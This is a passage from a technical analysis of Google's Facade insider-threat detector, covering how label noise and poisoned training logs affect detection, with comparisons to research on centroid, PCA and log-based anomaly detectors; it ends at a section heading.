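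All the results assume that analysts recognise an attack whenever they examine one. In the earlier version of the paper, Kantchelian and colleagues write that analysts may find even a few highly anomalous actions hard to interpret, because they don't know enough about the person's work. An engineer who opens another team's hardware plans may be helping that team, and analysts can't tell from the log. In practice, analysts could therefore catch fewer than three or four volunteers.

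Facade's record in daily use is somewhat reassuring. Within its first weeks, it uncovered several serious malicious events that nobody had suspected, including early reconnaissance for an attack. Kantchelian and colleagues don't report how many alarms analysts examined to find them, or how many attacks Facade has missed since.

Facade covers neither service accounts, which programs use to log in, nor AI agents. It would leave a growing share of the activity unchecked at a company where agents open more and more of the documents.

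### No rival on the same logs

Kantchelian and colleagues published the model's code and examples of how to prepare the data, but not the logs or the trained model. The logs would reveal how much Google invests in different projects, and the trained model contains employees' usernames. So other companies can try Facade on their own logs, but outside researchers can't check the results from Google.

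Kantchelian and colleagues also didn't compare Facade with another detector. They explain that no public dataset contains both a history of who opened each document and a record of who works with whom. This is a good reason for not testing Facade on public data, but they could still have run a simpler detector on Google's own logs, such as one that flags any document a person opens that none of their colleagues had opened before. That would have shown how much the neural networks add.

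Published results for other detectors are of little help. Many come from the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset, a simulated log whose normal activity was generated by random sampling. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are much less predictable, so a detector tested on this dataset will probably raise more false alarms at a real company. Even on the simulated data, false-positive rates are often too high. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) reports a recall of 99.43% with a false-positive rate of 5.71%. A company that checked each of 100,000 employees once with such a detector would get about 5,700 false alarms.

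More realistic simulations might eventually allow a fair comparison. *Chimera* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to simulate insider threats, because real company data are rarely accessible and the existing public datasets are small or unrealistic. A simulation useful for testing Facade would have to include meetings, code reviews and document histories. It would also need the odd but innocent behaviour that causes most false alarms, which is probably the hardest part to imitate.

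## Random errors in the training data

A share φ (phi) of the synthetic positives may really be normal events, and a share θ (theta) of the natural events may be random pairings of a person and a document that the log recorded by mistake. With unlimited data, neither labeling error would change how a classifier ranks events. With real data, θ is much more harmful because it hides the differences between the most anomalous events, which are the ones analysts examine. When Google tested both errors on Facade, detection got worse as θ rose, while a φ of up to 5% seemed to improve it.

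### Normal events among the synthetic positives

Suppose a bug in the swapping program leaves a share φ of the pairs unswapped. Each unswapped pair is a real event, such as a payroll clerk opening a payroll table, but it enters the training data labeled "anomalous".

The lift theorem can handle this, because its proof uses only two numbers for each pair: its probability among the natural events and its probability among the synthetic positives. The first is still P(a, c). The second was P(a)P(c) and is now (1 − φ)·P(a)P(c) + φ·P(a, c). The classifier ranks events by the ratio of the two. If L is the true lift, it follows that this ratio, or measured lift, is

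L / ((1 − φ) + φL).

The measured lift rises whenever L does, so the ranking stays the same. When L is small, the measured lift is close to L/(1 − φ), which is about 5% too high if φ is 5%. As L grows, the measured lift levels off and never exceeds 1/φ, which is 20 for the same φ.

Swaps that happen to be legitimate don't count towards φ, because P(a)P(c) already includes them.

### Random pairs in the log

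Suppose the logging system attributes a share θ of events to the wrong person, picked at random from the whole company, with busier people picked more often. If it attributes a chip designer's work to a payroll clerk, the log shows the clerk opening a chip diagram. This event looks exactly like a swap but is labeled "normal".

A pair's probability among the natural events is now (1 − θ)·P(a, c) + θ·P(a)P(c). Its probability among the synthetic positives is still P(a)P(c), because the errors don't change how often each action or context appears in the log. It follows from the theorem that the measured lift is

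(1 − θ)·L + θ.

This also rises with L, so the ranking again stays the same. But the measured lift cannot fall below θ, however rare the event really is.

Many real attribution errors are milder than this. For example, if the log mixes up two nurses who share a workstation, the entry probably describes something either could have done. The formula for θ applies to errors that pair people with documents as randomly as the swaps do.

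### Where the differences disappear

The table shows how each error changes the measured lift.

| True lift | Measured lift, θ = 1% | Measured lift, φ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 0.00000105 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.000105 |
| 0.001 | 0.0110 | 0.00105 |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 19.6 |

With θ at 1%, true lifts of 0.001 and 0.01 become 0.011 and 0.020, so a tenfold gap shrinks to less than twofold. With φ at 5%, the gap between the same two lifts stays almost exactly tenfold. φ instead compresses high lifts, turning 100 and 1,000 into 16.8 and 19.6. This hardly matters for detection, which doesn't require ranking very normal events against each other.

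A smaller gap is harder to measure with limited data. Suppose two kinds of event have true lifts of 0.001 and 0.01, and 1,000 of each would be expected by chance. A clean log would contain about 1 of the first kind and 10 of the second, while a noisy log with θ at 1% would contain about 11 and 20. Because these counts vary randomly, the rarer kind would turn up at least as often as the other about 0.2% of the time in the clean log and about 6% of the time in the noisy one.

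The problem is much worse for the very low lifts that matter in a large log. With θ at 1%, lifts of one in a million and one in 10,000 become 0.0100 and 0.0101. Telling them apart as reliably as in a clean log would take about 200 times as much data.

### What the general theory predicts

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, study a more general form of this problem, in which each of two classes of training data contains examples from the other. One of their motivating examples is from nuclear physics, where a supposedly pure sample of neutrons always contains some gamma rays. They prove that the best possible classifier for the contaminated classes has the same ROC curve as the best one for clean classes, provided the contaminated fractions of the two classes add up to less than 1.

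For a detector trained on swaps, the shares of the two errors are φ and θ. When both errors occur, the measured lift is ((1 − θ)L + θ) / ((1 − φ) + φL). This rises with L exactly when φ + θ is below 1. If the sum were above 1, most labels would in effect be the wrong way round, and the ranking would reverse.

Blanchard and colleagues also show that the alarm threshold has to change. For example, a team that raises an alarm whenever the measured lift is below 0.001 would get no alarms if θ were 1%. A team that examines the highest-ranked events each day wouldn't have this problem.

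Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, work out what happens to the area under the ROC curve. If A is the area on clean test data, the area on test data with both errors is

(1 − φ − θ)·A + (φ + θ)/2.

The reason is easiest to see with θ alone. The area under the ROC curve is the share of comparisons in which a synthetic positive scores higher than a natural event. If a share θ of the natural events are random pairs, as the synthetic positives are, then a share θ of the comparisons are between two random pairs, and the synthetic positive scores higher in half of them. The other comparisons are unaffected.

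This is useful for a team that has to use noisy logs to choose between detectors. If the test set is big enough, the detector with the larger area on noisy data also has the larger area on clean data, so the team can choose without knowing φ or θ.

But the area is a poor guide to the damage, because it summarizes the whole ROC curve, while θ does its damage at the far left. If A is 0.95, a θ of 1% reduces the measured area to 0.946, and a φ of 5% reduces it to 0.928. Menon and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a trained model's area can fall short of the ideal. Noise multiplies this limit by 1/(1 − φ − θ), which raises it by about 1% for this θ and 5% for this φ. By both measures, φ looks like the bigger problem, because the formulas depend only on the sum of the two errors.

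### Facade's two noise tests

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the effects of both errors using the exercise in which 15 volunteers looked for secrets at Google. They added wrong labels to the training data, trained each version of the model five times, and measured how highly it ranked the volunteers' 980 attack events.

For the φ test, the researchers moved random natural events into the synthetic positives until they made up a chosen share of them. Shares up to 5%, the largest reported, did no harm and seemed to help. The highest-ranked attack event had an average false-positive rate below one in a million, compared with just under three in a million for the ordinary model. At about 27 million events a day, analysts would reach the attack event after examining fewer than 27 events a day instead of about 80.

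For the θ test, Kantchelian and colleagues moved random swaps into the natural events. With θ below 1%, Facade could still find some attack events when analysts examined 1 event in 100,000. Detection clearly got worse as θ rose. They note that a θ of 1% or more roughly corresponds to at least 1% of a company's log entries naming a random person, which most companies would consider unacceptable. So the test is fairly reassuring about ordinary logging errors. A company with logs that bad would have the further problem of scoring misattributed events as they came in.

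The algebra explains why θ does more harm than φ, even though Kantchelian and colleagues used a φ of up to 5%, and why that harm would appear at very low false-positive rates. It doesn't determine how much θ Facade can tolerate. When θ is 0.1%, measured lifts can't fall below 0.1%, far above the lifts that analysts would want to distinguish in a log with billions of events. How much this floor matters depends on how well the model pools similar events, which the theorem doesn't cover.

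The algebra also doesn't explain why φ would help. With unlimited data, φ doesn't change the ranking, so any improvement must come from the limits of the data or the model, or from luck. Luck is a serious possibility because the figure below one in a million is for a single attack event.

### Why wrong labels might help

Kantchelian and colleagues believe that φ helped because it acts like label smoothing, a technique that makes classifiers less confident. With label smoothing, the training targets for the two classes might be 0.95 and 0.05 instead of the usual 1 and 0, so pushing predictions ever closer to certainty no longer reduces the loss. Flipping 5% of the labels at random has the same effect on average, at least for the logistic loss.

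φ could have a large effect on Facade's confidence. Suppose training uses ten synthetic positives for each natural event. For a very ordinary event with a lift of 1,000, the odds that a training example of that kind is natural are 1,000 to 10, a probability of about 99%. With φ at 5%, the measured lift can't exceed 20, so the odds are at most 20 to 10, a probability of about 67%. Training then does little to further lower the scores of events that already look normal, and the model may do better on the rest.

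Research on image generators supports treating the two kinds of error differently. In these systems, one network generates fake images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) recommends lowering the discriminator's target for real images from 1 to about 0.9, but warns against raising the target for fake ones above 0. If the targets are 1 − u for real examples and v for fake ones, and there are equally many of each, the ideal output is

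((1 − u)·L + v) / (L + 1),

where L is how common an example is among the real ones relative to the fake ones. Changing u only rescales the output. Raising v puts a floor under it, just as θ does. With u at 0 and v at 0.01, examples with an L of 0.001 and 0.01 get outputs of 0.011 and 0.020, almost the same figures as for a θ of 1%.

Lowering the target for real images is similar to adding φ, and raising the target for fake ones is similar to adding θ. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) explains that raising the target for fake examples misleads the discriminator most where they are common and real ones are rare. In Facade, real examples correspond to natural events and fake ones to swaps, so the most suspicious events are in that region.

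The evidence on label smoothing in general is mixed. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), some researchers found that it counteracts wrong labels, while others found that it smooths too much when many labels are wrong. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives the best amount of smoothing for noisy labels but leaves open whether smoothing helps when the labels are clean.

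A second explanation starts from the formula for φ. In *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) deliberately estimate L / ((1 − φ) + φL) instead of L, because L is hard to estimate when it is very large in places. They prove that their estimates of how much two distributions differ converge faster when the ratio has a lower maximum. With φ at 5%, this ratio is at most 20.

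Their examples use only 300 points from each distribution and values of 50% and 95% in place of φ, so they are weak evidence of what 5% would do for a neural network trained on billions of events. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) gives a more direct reason to expect a benefit. It cites experiments in which ratios estimated by classifiers were severely biased when the two distributions barely overlapped. Most swaps are unlike anything in the logs, so the overlap here is probably small too. But the paper recommends a different training objective to fix this, not wrong labels.

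Both explanations are plausible and closely related, because each relies on limiting how normal an event can look. Testing Facade with ordinary label smoothing would be a good next step. Kantchelian and colleagues suggest research in this direction and hope it might also make the detector less dependent on clean logs.

### A loss function for unreliable labels

Kantchelian and colleagues expected some wrong labels from the start, and chose Facade's loss function partly for that reason. It compares each natural event with the synthetic positives in the same batch. Let t be the synthetic positive's score minus the natural event's score, divided by a constant that sets the scale. Leaving out an adjustable margin, the penalty is

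- 0 if t is above 0, because the synthetic positive scores higher, as it should;
- t²/2 if t is between −1 and 0;
- −t − 1/2 if t is below −1.

The slope of this penalty, or gradient, determines how strongly a comparison changes the model, and its size never exceeds 1. If a clerk's ordinary visit to a payroll table is mislabelled as a synthetic positive, t might be −5, and the gradient's size would be 1. With a purely quadratic penalty, it would be 5, and the worst-labelled examples would have the most influence. Kantchelian and colleagues rejected two well-known loss functions because their gradients have no such limit.

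Comparing events in pairs also makes some errors cancel out. When a natural event is mislabelled as a positive, training compares it with other natural events, and it scores higher than some and lower than others. On average, these comparisons give the model no information about which events are normal. The same is true when a random pair recorded as natural is compared with swaps.

Another part of the loss function can undo some of this protection. Facade averages the penalties for each natural event, raises each average to a power ω, and combines the results. A larger ω makes training concentrate on natural events with high scores, which are the most likely to be random pairs with the wrong label. Suppose 99 natural events in a batch have an average penalty of 0.1 and one misattributed event has an average penalty of 2. Each average has the same weight when ω is 1, but raising ω to 2 gives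 the misattributed event 20 times the weight of any other. A high ω is therefore risky when the logs may be noisy, even if it works well on held-out data with the same errors.

Random errors can do harm even when the gradient is bounded. Blanchard and colleagues cite earlier proofs that methods based on convex losses, such as Facade's, can fail when labels are randomly wrong. These proofs are consistent with the lift theorem, because a real model has to trade off its fit on some pairs against its fit on others, and wrong labels can change that trade-off.

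*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) studies symmetric losses, for which ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) is the same for every t. With such a loss, random errors shrink the differences between models' expected losses but don't change which model is best, so training can maximise the area under the ROC curve even when the error rates are unknown. Facade's loss isn't symmetric, since the sum is 1.5 when t is 2 and 4.5 when t is 5. However, a useful symmetric loss can't be convex, which generally makes training harder.

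### Noise in other logs

Other recent tests on logs are hard to compare with Facade's. In *LogCDM*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Yoo (2026) trained a detector on computer system logs, using normal sessions first and then a smaller set that included real labelled anomalies. They measured how wrong labels in this second set affected F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Wrong labels | F1, file-system logs (HDFS) | F1, supercomputer logs (BGL) |
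|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.870 |
| 1% | 0.955 | 0.825 |
| 5% | 0.910 | 0.775 |

A noise level of 1% here can mean a much larger φ. The second training set for the file-system logs has 60,381 sessions, of which 1,768 are anomalies. If the wrong labels were spread evenly, 1% noise would mislabel about 590 normal sessions as anomalies, and these would make up a quarter of the sessions with that label. At 5% noise, they would make up nearly two-thirds. An F1 of 0.910 is surprisingly good under those conditions. Synthetic positives avoid this problem because a team can make as many as it wants.

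Talukdar and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which 1% noise cut another detector's performance by 37%. They attribute their model's robustness to label smoothing and to the first round of training on normal sessions. They didn't test the model without label smoothing, so the comparison is weak evidence that smoothing helped. F1 at these rates is also little help in judging a detector that must raise at most one false alarm per 100,000 events.

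Errors in the recorded values may matter less than errors in the labels. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on sensor readings from a water-treatment testbed. Performance barely changed when they added random noise to between 1% and 10% of the normal training examples. However, the noise had a standard deviation of only 15% of each sensor's own, and they caution that larger or more systematic errors could have a different effect. Labelling real attacks as normal did far more damage to several of the same detectors. In *ContraLog* (2026), F1 on the file-system logs likewise fell to 62% when 5% of the abnormal sequences were mislabelled as normal.

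### Estimating the error rate

A company can get some idea of θ from its own logs, without labelled attacks. The measured lift can't be lower than θ, so the lowest lift in the log is an upper limit on θ. Suppose chance would predict a million visits by engineers to payroll documents, and the log contains 400. The measured lift is 0.0004, so θ can't be much more than 0.04%. If no engineer had a real reason to open these documents, all 400 visits might be logging errors.

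Blanchard and colleagues turn this idea into a general method for estimating contamination and prove that it converges to the right answer if some kinds of example are truly absent from the clean data. Menon and colleagues use a classifier's highest and lowest probabilities in a similar way. It is safest for a company to use kinds of event that would be expected very often by chance, because a lift of zero means little if only two events would be expected.

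The estimate applies only to errors spread across the company, as the swaps were. A fault that always attributes one team's work to another could make thousands of wrong entries look normal without changing the lowest lift.

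## Attack activity recorded as normal

A past theft in the training logs usually does far more harm than a random logging error. Random errors are spread across all combinations of people and documents, while thefts raise the lift of the combinations that the detector should flag. Google tested this by adding copies of its volunteers' attack to Facade's training data and labelling them normal. With four copies of each event, Facade still detected some of the attack. With 256 copies of each, it did worse than random guessing, even though the copies made up only about 0.0025% of the training data.

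### Ten thousand thefts or 100 million errors

Suppose a company logs 10 billion events a year. A million visits by engineers to payroll tables would be expected by chance, but the log contains only 100, so the lift (actual visits divided by expected visits) is 0.0001. If 1% of entries named a random person, 100 million entries would be wrong. About 10,000 of them would show an engineer opening a payroll table, which would raise the measured lift to about 0.01.

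Ten thousand real thefts of payroll tables by engineers would raise it just as much, and for this combination one theft does the same damage as 10,000 random errors.

More generally, let n be the number of events in the log and E the number of events of a certain kind expected by chance. Raising the lift of that kind by δ takes about δn random errors but only δE attacks. The ratio, n/E, is largest for combinations expected to be rare. If 1,000 visits by engineers to the executives' payroll tables were expected by chance in a log of ten billion events, one theft of those tables would raise the lift as much as about ten million random errors.

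Random errors raise all very low lifts by about the same amount, so with enough data the ranking stays the same, but poisoning changes it. For example, if payroll clerks opening chip diagrams have a lift of 0.001, engineers opening payroll tables start out ten times more suspicious than that. After 10,000 thefts are logged as normal, they look ten times less suspicious than the clerks. Collecting more logs with the same share of thefts wouldn't help.

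On the other hand, attacks recorded as normal do narrower damage than random noise, which makes every kind of attack harder to detect. The payroll thefts leave the lift of clerks opening chip diagrams at 0.001, so a good detector should still catch a clerk who steals chip designs.

### Copies of the volunteers' attack

Kantchelian and colleagues copied the 980 attack events from the exercise into the training data from before the exercise and labelled the copies normal. They varied the number of copies, trained the model five times for each number, and tested whether it could find the original 980 events. The table shows the copies as shares of Facade's roughly 10 billion training events.

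| Copies of each event | Mislabelled events | Share of training events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 0.00001% | finds some of the attack at 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 3,920 | 0.00004% | finds some of the attack at 1 in 100,000 |
| 16 | 15,680 | 0.00016% | finds some of the attack at 1 in 10,000 |
| 256 | 250,880 | 0.0025% | worse than random |

The last column gives the share of events that analysts examine, so going from four copies to 16 could give them ten times as many events to examine. At 256 copies, picking events at random would work better than using the detector.

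Poisoning did much more damage than random noise, with far fewer events. In the earlier noise test, Facade could still find attack events at 1 in 100,000 when random pairs made up just under 1% of the natural events. One percent would be 100 million events, about 400 times as many as the 256 copies. If the number of training events is nearer 2.6 billion, as an earlier version of the paper suggests, the ratio is about 100.

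The numbers of copies at which detection failed are also uncertain. Without poisoning, Facade found only four attack events at 1 in 100,000, so the result for four copies may depend on one or two events.

Four copies come to about 260 mislabelled events per volunteer, and 16 copies to about 1,050. Linwei Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files in about a year, so these are realistic amounts for one persistent thief. The 256 copies come to about 16,700 events per volunteer, or 46 a day for a year. A lone thief would be unlikely to generate that many, but a faulty program or a large group of AI agents could.

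### Why a single copy did so little

A detector that scored every person and document separately would have failed after one copy. Suppose a document appears in 200 of 10 billion events, and a user in 5,000. Chance would predict

200 × 5,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.0001

events in which that user opens that document. If the log contains one, the lift is 1/0.0001, or 10,000. A single recorded theft would therefore take the pair from a lift of zero, the most suspicious possible, to one that looks extremely normal.

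Facade kept finding attack events after four copies, so it can't work this way. Its tolerance probably comes from pooling similar people and similar documents, because a few thefts hardly change the overall pattern of engineers' visits to payroll tables.

The next table shows how much difference pooling makes when the copies are the only events of their kind in the log.

| Events of this kind expected by chance | Lift, 1 copy | Lift, 4 copies | Lift, 16 copies | Lift, 256 copies |
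|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (one user, one document) | 10,000 | 39,000 | 150,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.256 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 0.000016 | 0.000256 |

With a perfect classifier, analysts who examine 1 in 100,000 events would reach every event with a lift below 1 in 100,000. In the bottom row, they would catch the attack after four copies at that rate, and after 16 copies at a rate of 1 in 10,000. This matches Facade's pattern, but partly by luck, because the 980 events belong to many different kinds, and some kinds probably include dozens of the events.

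Pooling on this scale can't explain the result for 256 copies. A lift of 0.000256 is still very low, so the attack should have ranked as far more suspicious than ordinary work, but Facade ranked it as less suspicious. Apparently, with enough repetition, the network learned to recognise the copied events or something close to them.

Facade's training may also have contributed to its tolerance. Training takes only a few hours, so the network probably trains on each event only a few times, and the loss function limits the influence of any one comparison. But the influence of repeated copies of an event accumulates, and a large ω could make poisoning more harmful, as it does with random errors.

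If pooling is the main explanation, a smaller company's detector should tolerate less attack activity in its log. With 10 million events instead of 10 billion, the company would expect 1,000 events of a given kind by chance where Google would expect a million. Four thefts would then raise the lift to 0.004 instead of 0.000004. The share of the log that Facade tolerated at 1 in 100,000 would be about four events in the smaller log.

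### Whether this was the worst case

Kantchelian and colleagues say their test studies the "worst-case effects of access abuse" in historical logs. The test may well be too harsh for earlier thefts that were not meant to poison the logs. It trains the model on the same events that it later has to find, with the same people, documents and lists of colleagues. An earlier thief would usually be a different person looking for different documents, so the old thefts would resemble the next one only in a general way and should do less to hide it.

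*IMPACT* (2026), which presents a time-series anomaly detector, uses a similar design, contaminating the training data with a small portion of the test anomalies. It explains that a model trained on such data mistakes test anomalies for normal when they resemble the contaminating ones. Most of the detectors it compares got steadily worse as contamination rose from 2% to 10%. How much the contamination harms detection of less similar anomalies is a separate question.

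Google could investigate this with data it already has by copying one volunteer's events into the training data, then testing the model on two others, one with the same goal and one with a different goal. If only the first volunteer's events became harder to find, old thefts would matter much less than the published test suggests.

The test may understate the harm from even accidental poisoning in one respect. If an insider had really opened the documents during the training year, the documents' histories would include that person as a past visitor, which would also make later visits look less suspicious. Kantchelian and colleagues apparently copied events into the training data without changing these histories, so their test would leave out this effect. The effect matters most when a thief is still active and keeps returning to the same documents.

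Deliberate poisoning could also harm the detector more than this test did. The researchers copied all 980 events equally, including ones unlikely to raise an alarm, such as company directory lookups. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could choose activity that did more damage per event. Nobody has measured how much more damage this would do to Facade.

An attacker who plants events in the logs would face some obstacles. The detector already in use scores these events as they happen, so they could raise an alarm. Kantchelian and colleagues also expect that attempts to evade Facade may make an attacker easier to catch with Google's rule-based systems. Facade merges one person's visits to the same resource within a two-hour period, so somebody who reopens a document fifty times in an afternoon adds only two or three events to the training data.

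Protecting logs from tampering is useful, but an accurate record of a theft can still poison the training data if the team labels it normal. *MirGuard* (2025) concerns a detector that analyses records of what programs do on a computer. The paper assumes that secure auditing keeps those records accurate, but still counts poisoned training data among the threats.

### A limit on what an attacker can do

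*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) does work out the worst case for a much simpler detector. The detector averages its training data to find a centre and flags anything further from the centre than a fixed radius. It updates the centre as new data arrive, so an attacker can try to shift the centre by adding data that the detector accepts as normal. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the detector and all its training data.

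The first case is an attacker who controls all the new data. If the detector keeps every point, the effort needed to move its centre grows exponentially with the distance, as earlier researchers had shown. Moving the centre by three radii would take at least 19 times as many points as the original training set. A detector that keeps only a fixed number of points can adapt to changes in normal activity, but it is easier to poison, because the same move would take only three times the original number.

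The result is much more reassuring if the attacker controls only a share ν of the new data. Let D be the distance that the centre has moved, in radii. Each planted point pushes the centre further by an amount proportional to 1 at most, and each normal point pulls it back, on average, by an amount proportional to D. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)·D, so on average the centre never moves further than

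D = ν / (1 − ν),

however long the attacker keeps going. With 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.05 radii, and with 15% it is about 0.18.

Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. The attacks lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so by the formula an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to make them look normal. In a simulation of the attack with the 15.2% figure, poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

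This is strong evidence that a limit on the attacker's share can protect a detector, but the proof assumes that normal traffic keeps the same average, which may not hold when a company reorganises. The limit also depends heavily on the detector's design. Facade did worse than random when poisoning made up 0.0025% of its training data, about 2,000 times less than 5%.

The difference makes sense because a centroid detector has only one centre, and all normal traffic helps hold it in place. In Facade, engineers' visits to payroll tables look suspicious mainly because of the synthetic positives that show such visits, and the ordinary work of salespeople and chip designers contributes little. If there were only 100 of those positives, a few dozen thefts recorded as normal could make the detector much worse at flagging such visits.

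Kloft and Laskov also propose a safeguard in which the detector holds new data for a day or so before learning from them, checks its false-positive rate, and stops updating if the rate gets too high. In their experiments, 0.5% was a reasonable limit. The safeguard works for a centroid because moving the centre towards an attack leaves some normal traffic outside the boundary. It would probably be less useful for Facade. Poisoning can make engineers' visits to payroll tables look normal without making anybody else's work look suspicious, so false alarms might not rise.

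Before relying on a detector, a team could also estimate how many poisoned examples it can withstand. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* derives such estimates for three standard detectors and checks them against the number needed on common test datasets. Kantchelian and colleagues give no similar estimate for Facade, and one would be much harder to derive for a large neural network.

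### Estimators that resist extreme values

Another defence is to change how the detector learns what is normal. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied network detectors based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which normal data vary. The detector flags traffic that doesn't fit these directions. The paper showed that an attacker who adds traffic during training can distort them enough to hide a later denial-of-service attack.

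PCA is vulnerable because it measures variation by squaring each deviation. If nine readings deviate from the average by 1 and a tenth by 10, the tenth contributes 100 of the 109 in the sum of squares. A median-based measure of spread would still be 1. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced PCA with a method that resists extreme values in a similar way, and poisoned training data harmed the new detector much less.

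Seventeen years later, PCA was among the most robust detectors in the water-plant tests by Ozbek and colleagues. They added real attack readings to the normal training data, equal to 1% to 10% of its original size. The table gives F1 with clean training data and the lowest F1 across their contamination tests.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean | F1, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | how well a neural network reconstructs the sequence | 0.881 | 0.439 |
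| Local Outlier Factor | how crowded its neighbourhood is | 0.876 | 0.216 |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.200 |
| PCA | fit to the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.768 |
| Isolation Forest | how easily random splits separate it | 0.733 | 0.733 |

The good result for PCA is compatible with the older one because the two studies tested different kinds of contamination. Rubinstein and colleagues studied an attacker who was trying to distort PCA, while Ozbek and colleagues added existing attack readings that nobody had designed for that purpose, and they state that these are not worst-case attacks. They also tried choosing the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, but at low levels of contamination this often did less harm than choosing at random. A detector can therefore cope well with accidental contamination and still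 be easy to poison on purpose.

The table also fits the explanation for the difference between Facade and the centroid detector. The nearest-neighbour detector uses only the fifth-closest training reading, so five similar attack readings in the training data can make the next one look normal. Contamination of 1% reduced its F1 from 0.848 to 0.335. Its lowest F1 was slightly below the score of about 0.22 that a detector would get on these data by flagging every reading. Isolation Forest builds each of its 100 trees from only 256 readings, of which two or three would be attacks at 1% contamination, and its F1 did not fall. But it was one of the least accurate detectors when the data were clean. A security team may have to choose between a detector that can learn fine distinctions and one that is hard to poison.

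These losses may overstate the harm old attacks would do. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided the readings at random, so two readings taken moments apart during the same attack could end up in the training and test sets. The contamination would then be almost identical to what the detector has to find, as in Google's test. The readings added to the LSTM autoencoder's training data apparently even include some from the test period.

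### Tests on logs, and a real intruder

Few researchers have measured poisoning on security logs, perhaps because most assume it won't happen. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) notes that researchers who train network detectors on normal traffic generally assume the training data is clean.

*ContraLog* is an exception. Its detector found 74.6% of abnormal file-system sessions after clean training, but 60.0% when 5% of the abnormal sessions were labelled "normal". The decline was moderate up to 2% and steeper from 3%. The paper's description suggests that the mislabelling percentages are shares of the abnormal sessions, which make up about 3% of the dataset. If so, 5% of them would be only about 0.15% of all sessions. Many of these abnormal sessions are system faults rather than attacks, but the effect on the detector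 should be similar.

Only one of these recent tests involved a real intruder who was already present when the logs began. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five detectors that use provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. On one customer's computer, an intruder had been stealing information since before any such detector was in place. The researchers trained the detectors on four days of logs that contained the intruder's activity and tested them on one more day.

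Four of the five detectors had an area under the ROC curve between 0.42 and 0.54, which is about as good as guessing. The fifth, Nodlink, reached 0.94. Xiao and colleagues explain that the malicious activity was still a small minority of the training data, so Nodlink continued to treat it as anomalous. This result is encouraging, but Nodlink raised more than 1,500 false alarms while finding an average of 11.4 of the 12 malicious processes, so it would be of limited use to a company with strict limits on false alarms.

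The other four failures should not be attributed to poisoning, because the same detectors also did badly on a different attack, for which the training logs came from the four days before it began. Their areas under the curve on that attack were between 0.39 and 0.64, so they might well have missed this intruder even after training on clean logs.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the detectors on clean logs from an isolated test machine. Nodlink's area fell from 0.94 to 0.55, while three of the other four detectors improved somewhat. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of poisoning either, because the test machine's logs also lacked most of the customer's ordinary activity. For Nodlink, at least, learning what was normal on the customer's computer helped more than training on logs without an intruder.

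## How contamination changes false alarms and missed attacks

Contamination can harm a detector by changing the scores of events or by moving the alarm threshold. The thefts that Google copied into Facade's training data changed the scores. The threshold can move if a team sets it using past events that it assumes are benign. Fifty undetected attacks among a million such events can halve the number of false alarms, but the detector will also miss some attacks that it would otherwise have caught.

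### A fixed number of alarms

Suppose analysts examine the 100 highest-scoring events each day, out of ten million events that include ten attack events. A detector trained on clean logs puts five of the attack events in the top 100, while a detector trained on poisoned logs puts only one there. Recall falls from 50% to 10%, but false alarms rise only from 95 to 99, so the false-positive rate stays at about one in 100,000.

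With a fixed audit budget, contamination therefore lowers recall and has almost no other effect. The damage is hard to see because the team gets 100 alarms a day whether or not the detector works. Most days presumably include no attack, so a long run of false alarms is weak evidence that something is wrong.

### A threshold based on past scores

Other teams choose a false-positive rate and look for the threshold that will produce it. However, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that with most detectors, the false-alarm rate at a given threshold is unclear until the team starts using the detector. Teams usually address this by scoring past events they believe are benign, called calibration events, and setting the threshold so that only the target share of them score above it.

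Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study a precise version of this method. Suppose there are n calibration events, and k of them score at least as high as a new event. The method computes

p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

and raises an alarm if p is no larger than the target rate α. If the calibration events are all benign, a new benign event from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of raising a false alarm is at most α. This holds for good and bad detectors alike, as long as the detector didn't train on the calibration events.

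With n calibration events, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a target false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 events. With fewer, the detector could never raise an alarm. This happened when Bashari and colleagues set a target of 1% and calibrated on only the normal images among 50 that they had labelled. Checking 99,999 events by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 8,000 hours, so a company with a very low target will have to calibrate on events that nobody has checked.

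### Fifty attacks in a million events

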